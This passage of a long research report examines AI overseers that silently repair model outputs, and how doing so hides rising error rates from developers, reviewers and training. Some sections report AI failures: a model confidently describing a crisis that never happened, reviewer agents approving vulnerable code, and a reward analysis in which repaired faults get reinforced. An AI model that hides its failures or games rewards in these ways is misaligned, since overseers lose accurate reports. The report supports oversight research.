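| Sound, but broken by the overseer | 95 | 90 |
| Wrong on release | 120 (1.2%) | 140 (1.4%) |
| Changed by the overseer | 570 | 1,040 |

After the update, the assistant makes twice as many mistakes, but the share of released functions that are wrong rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. A reviewer who reads 500 released functions a week would expect to find 7 wrong ones instead of 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

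Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of faulty outputs that the overseer catches and repairs correctly, and b the share of sound outputs that it breaks. Then

released error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)b

Each additional percentage point of model error adds 1 − d − b points to the released rate, which is 0.04 points here. A better overseer makes the released rate depend less on the model's error rate. If the overseer never broke a sound function, doubling the model's error rate would double the released rate, but only from 0.25% to 0.5%, which is also hard to detect in a sample of 500.

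Nobody can infer the model's error rate from the released rate either. The same 1.2% would result if the assistant made mistakes in only 1% of functions and the overseer caught 79% of them.

Users notice little while the overseer works, but if it breaks down for a day, one function in ten will be wrong instead of one in twenty. Developers who saw the 1.4% error rate and put the assistant into another product without the overseer would underestimate its error rate there by a factor of seven. They would have seen the problem if they had checked the number of repairs, which rose from 570 to 1,040 in the first week.

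### Failures that a person noticed first

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of hidden failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing digests of news and research, and sends the results by chat. It has 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Wu investigated 22 incidents, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, in which something was failing while every automated indicator stayed green.

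A person found about 70% of these failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis. Unit tests found almost none, partly because the study left out any failure that a test had caught. The 70% is a rough estimate from one system with an unusually attentive operator, and it excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Most of these incidents did not involve an overseer repairing an output, but some lost the evidence of a failure in much the same way. When the model failed to write a weekly review, backup code filled the page with leftover headings, and the status file still recorded that the model had written it. The page looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks. In another incident, a daily audit counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the audit left them out and reported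 that every rule held.

Logging a problem did not always help. One component ran without its usual filter for five days because it could not find a file it needed. It logged the problem, but nobody read the entry.

In one case, a programming mistake gave a model error messages instead of the notes it was supposed to summarize. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. An overseer that uses a model for repairs could similarly receive an error message instead of a draft and turn it into a fluent answer.

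Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. Checks added after the incidents now at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. This suggests that automated checks mostly guard against failures somebody has already seen. If an overseer repairs a fault before anyone sees it, nobody has a reason to add a check for it.

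### Vulnerabilities that passed tests and review

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent systems on 150 Python security tasks, all with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Of 1,030 valid results, 252 passed the syntax and functional checks but triggered a security scanner or scored high on a measure of risk. The researchers reviewed these 252 by hand and confirmed 170 as vulnerable. They had picked many of the tasks to find varied failures, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often such failures occur in general.

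In 82 cases the agent left out a required protection, in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around, and in the other 52 it introduced a new vulnerability. One task was to fix code that built a system command from user input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

Four of the seven systems divide the work among several agents, often including one that reviews the result. They produced 115 of the 170 failures. In at least 87 of those, a reviewer agent did not stop the flaw. For instance, a planning agent asked for code to read a file the user named but did not specify that it should read only from a safe folder. A second agent wrote the code as planned, and the reviewer approved it after checking that it did everything in the plan.

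The study cannot show how many flaws reviewer agents catch, because the 170 flaws would not include any that a reviewer caught and another agent then fixed. The reviewers ran on the same model as the agents whose work they checked, and a newer or different model might do better. Still, a reviewer that judges a repair against the plan tends to miss whatever the plan left out.

Of the 52 new vulnerabilities, 32 were in configuration, outside the code under repair, and often in files the agents had created alongside the patch. Anyone who compared only the old and new versions of the target function would have missed them.

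### Whether software should stop or carry on

Software engineers disagreed about hidden failures decades ago. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) argued for fail-fast design, in which a module either works correctly or detects the fault, signals a failure and stops. A spare module then takes over, so users notice at most a short delay.

Gray worked for Tandem, which sold computers built this way. Over seven months, customers reported 166 failures across more than 2,000 systems, or about one for every 7.8 years of operation. Gray thought customers reported only half their failures, which would mean one failure every 3.8 years. Conventional systems of the time failed about every one or two weeks.

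The spare module often succeeds at the operation that stopped the first one. Gray conjectured that this happens because most faults left in mature software are transient. They depend on timing or a passing hardware problem and disappear on a second try. If the same input causes the same fault every time, the spare stops too.

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, wanted programs to keep running despite such repeated faults. They built a compiler that adds a check to each memory access in C code. When a program tries to write outside an array, the added code discards the write. When it tries to read outside one, the code makes up a value. The made-up values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often, so that a loop that ends only when it reads a particular value will probably end.

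The researchers compared this version of each of five programs with a version that stopped at the first memory error. Three of the programs show the range of results.

| Program | What triggers the error | Version that stops | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, an email reader | A message with an unusual sender field | Closes at startup, so the user cannot read any mail | Shortens the field in the message list and shows it correctly in the message |
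| Apache, a web server | A request for a specially built address | Replaces the affected process each time | Answers correctly, with 5.7 times the throughput during an attack |
| Sendmail, a mail server | Every check for new mail | Never gets past startup | Delivers all of several hundred thousand messages |

Apache replaces a stopped process with a new one, much as Gray recommended, and this kept it running, though more slowly. Restarting Pine would not have helped, because it would have closed again on the same message.

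All five programs kept working acceptably, largely because an error in one request has little effect on the next. Rinard and colleagues expected worse results for numerical programs, where one invented value can spread through the whole calculation. An AI agent on a long task is probably more like a numerical program, since its later steps build on earlier ones.

Rinard and colleagues acknowledged that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research". Their compiler can optionally log memory errors. The log recorded one every time Sendmail woke up to check for mail, although Sendmail delivered everything correctly. The version of Sendmail that stops at memory errors would not start, which made the same fault impossible to overlook.

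They also warned that developers might rely on the technique and take less care, and suggested banning it during development. Stopping a program at that stage does little harm, and people who can fix the fault are at hand. The same reasoning favours rejecting faulty outputs while a new AI system is in testing, even if its overseer will repair them once people depend on the system.

Fail-fast design does not guarantee that anyone fixes the fault. A Tandem study that Gray cites found that many outages came from known bugs whose fixes customers had not installed. Most customers were slow to install changes and relied on the system's fault tolerance in the meantime. But a fail-fast module is designed to signal its failure, while a program that carries on after an error leaves no trace unless someone turns on the log.

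### Tolerated faults that become permanent

Under the robustness principle, an old rule of Internet design, programs should follow protocols strictly when sending messages and tolerate mistakes when receiving them. In one version, they should also discard faulty input without sending an error message, so even a program that rejects input can hide a failure. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that too much tolerance can make mistakes permanent.

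Suppose a new program sends slightly malformed messages. If the programs that receive them cope, its developers see no error and release it. Once enough people use it, every later program has to cope with the same malformed messages. This widespread tolerance is one of two stable situations that Thomson and Schinazi describe. In the other, most existing programs are strict, so new ones have to correct their mistakes before they can communicate with anyone.

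Working around a fault from the sending side has a similar result. Some servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. So many of these servers were in use that clients had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. Anyone making a new client then had to know a rule that existed only because of the bug in those servers.

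An overseer that always repairs the same fault could create a similar dependence. Other programs would come to expect the repaired form, and the model's developers would get no complaints. Anyone who replaced the overseer would have to reproduce its repairs, including undocumented ones. But the problem is easier to solve than on the Internet if one company controls both the model and the overseer and can change them together.

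Thomson and Schinazi recommend stopping with an error in situations the rules do not cover, and sending a detailed error message to whoever made the mistake. For an AI overseer, that means informing the model's developers as well as correcting the output. Thomson and Schinazi allow temporary workarounds for software that is hard to update, ideally with a written plan for removing them.

Being too strict can also fail. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, originally required a router to reset its whole connection to a neighbour after one invalid update. Many routers instead used milder responses, such as dropping only the affected route. A later standard documented this practice and set precise rules for each kind of error. An overseer's designers could similarly agree on a fixed repair for each known fault, so that everyone knows what the overseer will do. The Internet Architecture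 Board approved RFC 9413 by a broad majority but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that its advice applies in every situation.

### Keeping the original and marking the repair

The simplest remedy is to store the draft, the released version and the difference between them. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which AI agents repair faults in data processing. The system keeps a permanent record of each action, including who or what started it and who approved it. Where possible, the agents submit changes as proposals that engineers can read before the changes take effect. Eshun, Murage and colleagues have not tested the design experimentally.

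For the array function, an overseer's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft | `return array[index];` |
| Released version | `if (index >= 0 && index < len) return array[index]; return -1;` |
| Reason for the flag | No bounds check |
| Assumptions | Negative positions are invalid, and −1 can stand for an error |
| Check after the repair | Passed tests that the overseer had not used while editing |
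| Other files changed | None |
| Status | Repaired, no human review |
| Notified | The user and the assistant's developers |

The assumptions should have their own line because they are the easiest part for a user to correct. For example, a user who wanted −1 to mean the last element would see at once that the repair is wrong.

Stored drafts also let reviewers grade a sample of the assistant's own work. In the example with 10,000 functions, a sample of 500 drafts would contain about 25 faulty ones before the update and 50 after it, a much clearer increase than from 6 to 7.

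If an overseer removes personal data or passwords, an archive of the original drafts will still contain them. Designers can restrict access to the archive, delete drafts after a set time, or store only the type and position of what the overseer removed. The last option protects people best but makes it harder to judge whether the overseer was right to remove something.

A separate "repaired" status distinguishes repaired outputs from those that passed unaided. Eshun and colleagues also distinguish repairs that only a program has verified from those that a person has confirmed, because a system may recover by coincidence and their agents consult past repairs when they diagnose new faults.

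A new status can still be left out of the reports, as "error" was in Wu's audit. One safeguard is to require that the counts of outputs passed, repaired, rejected, regenerated and escalated, plus those on which the overseer crashed, add up to the number it received. If the totals differ, some outcome is missing from the report.

### Counting repairs and limiting them

The number of repairs is easy to collect and, in the earlier example, far more revealing than the released error rate. If faults occur independently, the weekly count would usually stay within about 50 of the expected 570. An alarm set at 650 would rarely go off by chance but would go off in the first week after the update. Real faults tend to cluster, so designers would need to set the alarm level from their own data.

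An alarm does not identify the cause, because the count could also rise if users ask for harder functions or someone makes the overseer stricter. Grading a sample of stored drafts would help tell these explanations apart.

A falling count also needs attention, since it could mean that the model has improved or that the overseer has stopped working. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran no code for months and passed every time. Wu found them by deliberately introducing a violation that a new check should have caught. Operators can test an overseer the same way, by occasionally giving it known faults and checking whether it flags them.

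The overseer can stop repairing after a certain number of repairs and reject or escalate instead. Eshun and colleagues' example policy allows five automatic retries a day for each data pipeline. A limit like this forces someone to look at a recurring fault, and it limits the damage if the repairs are wrong. But it can interrupt a service that was working well despite the faults. Sendmail would have reached almost any limit within hours, while still delivering all its mail. For software that people depend on, it may be better to set an alarm at a low number of repairs and a stop at a much higher one.

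### Independent checks and human approval

Studies of program repair show why a repair needs a check that did not guide it. The study of agent systems gives some idea of what a separate check can add. Its scanner and risk score flagged 252 repairs that had passed the functional checks, and about two-thirds proved vulnerable. The other 82 were false alarms that a person had to rule out. The check also has to cover every file that the repair created or changed, because many of the new vulnerabilities were in configuration.

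Reading finished outputs is another independent check. Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as a user would, without writing any code, and reports that this kept finding more problems than the automated checks. Wu also has a model criticize the previous day's output. This critic found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also had bugs and once flagged a complete text as cut off.

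Some repairs are too risky to release based on automatic checks alone. Eshun and colleagues sort actions by risk. Their system may retry a failed task by itself, because that is usually harmless and easy to reverse. To reprocess a batch of data, it needs one person's approval and a confidence of at least 0.8 in its diagnosis. It may only recommend changes to a database's structure, which a person then carries out. The confidence threshold offers limited protection, since a model can be confident and wrong, and the researchers warn that models produce fluent explanations whether or not the evidence supports them.

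One of their examples combines several remedies. Another team renames a column from `customer_id` to `cust_id`, which could break 14 data models and two dashboards. The system prepares a correction for an engineer to approve, so the dashboards keep working. It also notifies the team that made the change, as Thomson and Schinazi recommend.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some record-keeping for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Most coding assistants and general chatbots are not in this class.

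As adopted in 2024, Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk and monitor it after release. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

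None of these articles mentions repair, but it is safer to read Article 12 as requiring companies to record repairs. A company could argue that its overseer is part of the system and that the logs need only cover what the whole system does. But from a log of released outputs alone, no one could tell that the model inside had started to fail more often, a situation that may pose a risk.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Silent repair makes several of these tasks harder. For example, if an AI overseer quietly changes an applicant's score, a recruiter cannot know that the score was changed or restore the original.

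These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law that postponed them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all four articles. These articles will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

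## How people supervise a system that corrects itself

A supervisor can detect a fault only if it leaves some sign, and a machine that corrects faults as they arise removes many of those signs. Pilots faced this problem decades before AI overseers existed. An autopilot keeps an aircraft on course by correcting small deviations, so the only sign of a worsening fault may be that the corrections get larger.

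### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents in high-risk industries on automatic equipment that gave the people in charge too little feedback. Critics in the 1980s often blamed "overautomation" instead.

One of Norman's cases is an airliner that leaked fuel from one wing. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance by slowly turning the control wheel, and neither pilot noticed. The flight engineer happened to see the level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines, and mentioned it. The captain noticed the turned wheel only after that. When the pilots switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll.

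Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

People can also fail to give feedback. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on landing after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain did not answer the first officer's calls, but this captain rarely did, so the first officer did not realize that anything was wrong. Norman used the case to show that a lack of feedback can cause an accident even without automation.

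Norman suggests that designers leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. Similarly, an overseer can add a bounds check just as well without telling anyone.

Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to give good feedback in general. It is easy to write a program that reports one known kind of compensation, but the next fault will involve a different system. A count of an overseer's repairs has the same limitation. Displaying the information may not be enough. In an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident.

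### China Airlines 006

Norman also discussed a China Airlines flight that fell more than 31,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives more detail about what the crew knew. The times below come from that report.

| Time | Aircraft and autopilot | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|
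| 10:11:10 | The outer right engine fails to speed up with the others | The engine's instruments |
| Next minute and a half | The autopilot keeps the wings nearly level by turning the wheel 6–10° left | Level wings and a slightly turned wheel |
| 10:12:42 | The engine flames out, and the aircraft starts to slow | The engine's instruments and the falling airspeed |
| 10:14:30 | The aircraft rolls through 20° to the right | The bank, on the attitude indicator |
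| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot, with the wheel about 23° left and the aircraft banked more than 45° right | The bank, on the attitude indicator |

The flight engineer noticed almost at once that the engine was not responding and later told the captain that it had flamed out, although Norman's summary gives the impression that the crew did not know. The crew did not notice how much the autopilot was compensating. For nearly three minutes, the heading changed by only about 4°. Only the falling airspeed and the wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not normally look at the wheel when scanning the instruments.

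The autopilot also could not move the rudder, which a pilot would have used to counter the uneven thrust. It could only roll the aircraft against the turn, which increased drag and slowed the aircraft further.

After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

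The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, who had become preoccupied with the engine and the airspeed. The captain had been trained to disconnect the autopilot and adjust the rudder after an engine failure. The investigators named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control. This masking explains the first three minutes better than the last 20 seconds, when the plane's bank was plainly visible on an instrument beside the airspeed indicator.

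### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair turboprop crashed on its approach to Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings. The pilots knew they were in icing conditions but probably did not realize that significant ice had built up. They accepted a controller's instruction to slow to 150 knots and left the flaps retracted. Ice makes a wing stall at a higher speed, but the stall warning was not adjusted for this and came only after the pilots had lost control.

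The autopilot was flying a left turn. When the aircraft began to bank too far left, the autopilot turned the wheel to the right. For about 15 seconds, the pilots could have seen the wheel and the aircraft going in opposite directions, but the wheel moved no more than 10° for roughly the first half of that time. About five seconds before the end, the captain drew the first officer's attention to the airspeed.

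The autopilot then disconnected itself. Without its correction, the aircraft rolled until it was nearly upside down. Simulator tests indicated that, until the autopilot disconnected, the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the wing's angle to the airflow.

With a light grip on the wheel, the pilots might have noticed it turning, but they could have felt the growing force only by flying manually. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the problem in time. The crew of another aircraft of the same type, Westair 7233, felt a shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled from side to side and lost 600 feet before they recovered. They had also switched on the wing de-icing, which may have helped save them too.

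The investigators attributed the Comair accident chiefly to failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, including inadequate standards for flight in icing. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* lists six earlier icing incidents with this type of aircraft. The investigators also recommended that pilots of turboprop airliners disconnect the autopilot when they activate the anti-ice systems, which removes the automation in those conditions. They further recommended that new aircraft warn the crew when the bank exceeds the autopilot's normal limit, which is the kind of feedback Norman wanted.

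An overseer could hand a problem to a person as suddenly as the Comair autopilot did. It might silently repair a worsening fault and escalate an output only once its repairs start to fail. The reviewer would then start with the hardest case, unaware of the ones already repaired. Code reviewers usually have more time than the Comair crew did, but they still need the history of repairs along with the escalated output.

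### Nurses who worked around failures

Unlike the pilots, who did not see the correction, the nurses in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) made the corrections themselves and knew about every one, but their hospitals still learned almost nothing. The researchers observed 26 nurses at nine US hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for an unnecessary procedure. The other 166 were what the researchers called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something got in the way.

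The nurses dealt with 93% of the problems by doing only what it took to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. One nurse ran out of clean linen at night, walked to another unit and took several sets. The patients got clean beds, but the people responsible for the linen did not learn of the shortage, and the other unit may have run short too.

In the remaining 7% of cases, the nurses also did something about the cause. The researchers counted even a brief mention of the problem to someone who could act on it. For example, an intensive care nurse moved a sleeping child to another ward on a specialized bed that had to be returned. The ward's nurse returned the bed and also called the intensive care manager to prevent a repeat.

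Tucker and Edmondson found the nurses dedicated and capable, and most of the problems simple. They explain the lack of learning by three features of hospital work that look like strengths:

- Hospitals valued nurses who solved problems on their own. About 70% of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected this, and asking for help could look like incompetence.
- Hospitals staffed their units so tightly that nurses had no time to investigate causes. Workarounds took up another 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift.
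- Managers had withdrawn from daily work to give nurses more independence. But many problems began in other departments, where nurses had little influence.

Nurses found successful workarounds rewarding, which gave them less reason to involve anyone else. Some had suggested changes but stopped when nobody responded.

The researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain the result. However, the sample is small, and the researchers spent a third of their observation time at one hospital.

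The study supports reporting repairs more than rejecting outputs, because a nurse who refused to fetch linen would have left patients in dirty beds. An AI overseer can report repairs more easily than a nurse can, since it can send a message in seconds and has no reputation to protect. But someone still has to read the reports and act on them, which the hospitals also failed to do.

### How AI suggestions shift a reviewer's judgment

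Even if a person reviews every repair, seeing the machine's answer can change the reviewer's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses are recorded beforehand) with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19, with five people labelling each excerpt. They chose from 20 themes, such as "family and friends" as a reason to get vaccinated.

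One group had no help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions, range across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

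The workers' answers shifted strongly towards the model's. Unanimous agreement was highest when the labels were already highlighted, the format closest to a finished repair. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

The suggestions did not save time, although workers who received them also had to answer an extra question about each set. These workers reported more confidence in their answers. They did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding, so they were probably not just clicking through. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) also found that people became more confident after seeing a model's answers.

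The shift was large enough to change conclusions. Workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without help and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. The shift also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that judges an overseer by how often reviewers approve its repairs could overrate it in the same way.

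These themes have no single right answer, so the shift does not prove that the workers' judgments got worse. Some may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have missed. Online workers may be easier to influence than specialists, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, when they could see its suggestions.

None of these three studies tested whether reviewers find the errors that remain in work an AI has edited. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they check whether an AI's review comments are valid, but this does not show how many bad comments they catch. The survey also found that 79% used AI to understand the code changes they were reviewing, so the AI may influence their view of a change before they judge it.

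The experiments also did not test whether it helps to show reviewers the original or to mark the changes. Another option is to delay the machine's answer. The AI company TinyFish describes how Paige Prostate, a tool that helps pathologists find cancer on tissue slides, shows its verdict on each slide only after the pathologist has recorded one. TinyFish gives no results for this approach. An overseer could similarly ask a reviewer to judge the original draft before seeing the repair. This should keep the first judgment independent, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

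### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers may not have that time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers have accepted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

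The company reached its target after ten months, but the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The human reviewers who remained involved increasingly approved changes without comment.

The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the extra load did not visibly harm the code. Automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer caught. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. The study by He and colleagues also covered only one company, which placed no limits on AI use.

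In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

Evidence is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less often than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that the gap came mainly from a few very active people.

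Review takes even longer when the change repairs a subtle fault, since checking the repair can require as much understanding as writing it. If a company adds an overseer that repairs outputs and relies on busy reviewers to catch its mistakes, the reviewers may approve many of the repairs without really checking them.

### People also tire of alerts

Rejections and warnings can instead become so frequent that people stop paying attention to them. Norman cited the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform operators. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts.

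TinyFish cites two medical studies of this effect. One followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the odds of a clinician accepting an alert were 30% lower for each additional alert during a patient's visit. If clinicians accepted half of all alerts in visits with one alert, they would accept about 19% in visits with five. Patients with complicated conditions probably trigger more alerts, so the number of alerts may not be the only cause.

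In the other study, a hospital changed its electronic record system. The number of drug alerts that interrupted staff rose sixfold, and acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. The new system may have differed in other ways too, but the fall is so large that nobody should assume people will respond to a warning just because it is serious.

An overseer that rejects outputs could cause the same fatigue. In the earlier example, an assistant writes 10,000 functions a week and the overseer flags 570 of them, about a sixth by mistake. If the overseer rejected or escalated all 570, someone would have to handle each one and might soon start approving them without looking. If it repaired them and alerted the developers once, when the weekly number jumped to 1,040, the alert would tell them about a real change. Such an alert is closer to the first officer's remark about correcting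 more and more.

Some repairs still need individual attention, and TinyFish suggests concentrating review on actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends regularly giving reviewers items with known answers that look like ordinary work, so managers can see whether each reviewer still catches faults. Adding a reviewer does not always improve the result. TinyFish cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

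None of these studies directly compares people who receive repaired outputs with people who see the same outputs rejected. Dip and colleagues compared repair and rejection on the same faults, but they measured the answers, not how human supervisors responded. The accidents and the hospital study show that silent correction can keep people uninformed, and the alert studies show that frequent interruptions can make them inattentive. None of this evidence shows which does more harm when people supervise an AI system.

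Researchers could run a direct test in which one group receives silent repairs, a second receives repairs with the changes marked, and a third receives rejections with reasons. They would then introduce a fault the overseer cannot handle and measure how soon each group notices. The test would have to run for weeks, because people need time to grow complacent or tired of alerts. Norman warned that supervisors become complacent when automation works properly for hundreds or thousands of hours.

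## What repaired outputs teach the model that produced them

A repair fixes one output, but whether the model stops making the mistake depends on how its developers use the repair in training. They can train the model on the repaired version, so that a coding assistant learns to include the bounds check it left out of an array function. They can also penalise the original, which makes the assistant less likely to write it again. If they do neither, the model gets no training signal, because the overseer has already fixed the mistake.

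### A repair that hides the fault from training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Suppose a coding assistant leaves out the bounds check in 5% of its functions. The developers slightly favour short code, so the assistant earns 1 for each released function that works, plus 0.02 if it leaves out the check. Each round of training multiplies the odds of leaving out the check by e^(10d), where d is the extra reward for leaving it out.

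| What happens to a function without the check | Reward with the check | Reward without it | Share without it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer rejects it | 1 | 0.02 | Almost 0% |
| The overseer repairs it, and the assistant gets full credit | 1 | 1.02 | 28% |
| The overseer repairs it, and the developers deduct 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | Almost 0% |

Without the bonus for short code, a repaired function that received full credit would earn as much as a sound one, and the share would stay at 5%. The share would also stay at 5% if the developers left repaired functions out of training.

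A better overseer can make the problem worse. Let q be the chance that a repair works, s the bonus for leaving out the check and k the deduction. Leaving out the check pays if

q + s − k > 1

With no deduction and a bonus of 0.02, the assistant still has a reason to include the check if the overseer's repairs work 95% of the time. If they work 99% of the time, that reason disappears and the fault becomes more common.

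### Shields that replace unsafe actions

Robotics researchers have studied this problem for years, because a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed placing a shield between the learning agent and its surroundings. Like an edit automaton, the shield can replace the agent's action before it takes effect.

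One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

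Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres. The shield keeps it closed, nothing overflows, and the agent receives a reward. The agent credits this reward to "closed", the action that took effect, but it also has to decide what to record for "open", the action it chose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- The agent gives "open" the same reward. Opening the valve then looks as good as leaving it closed, and the agent never has to learn to avoid it.
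- The agent records a punishment for "open". It can then learn that the action is unsafe without causing an overflow, but nothing guarantees that it will stop choosing it.

They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. They also described a shield that shows the agent only safe actions, so the agent never makes an unsafe choice it could learn from.

### Penalties that grow with the correction

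Many shields, also called safety filters, replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If a car's speed is limited to 50 km/h, choices of 60 and 120 both become 50 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A small change to an unsafe choice doesn't change the reward, so training gets no signal about how to improve that choice.

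A common remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (chosen action − released action)²

In the car example, the penalty is 100w for choosing 60 and 4,900w for choosing 120, so the agent has an incentive to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues tried several values of w and kept the filter running during the tests. TD3 and A2C are standard learning algorithms. Returns closer to zero are better.

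| Task | Measure | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing a small drone (TD3) | Interventions | 194 | 170 | 64 | 66 | 46 |
| | Return | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Managing a building's energy (TD3) | Interventions | 17.2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Return | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigating around obstacles (A2C) | Interventions | 57 | 66 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
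| | Return | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |

For the drone, the strongest penalty cut interventions by about three-quarters and improved the flying. In the building, penalties almost eliminated interventions, but the agents did worse at their task. In the navigation task, stronger penalties led to more interventions and much worse performance. An obstacle always stands between the start and the goal in that task, so the best route passes close to danger. Results varied a lot between runs, but a penalty clearly needs testing before anyone relies on it.

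### What happens when the shield is removed

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then measured their success in 1,000 random environments with and without the filter.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
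| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

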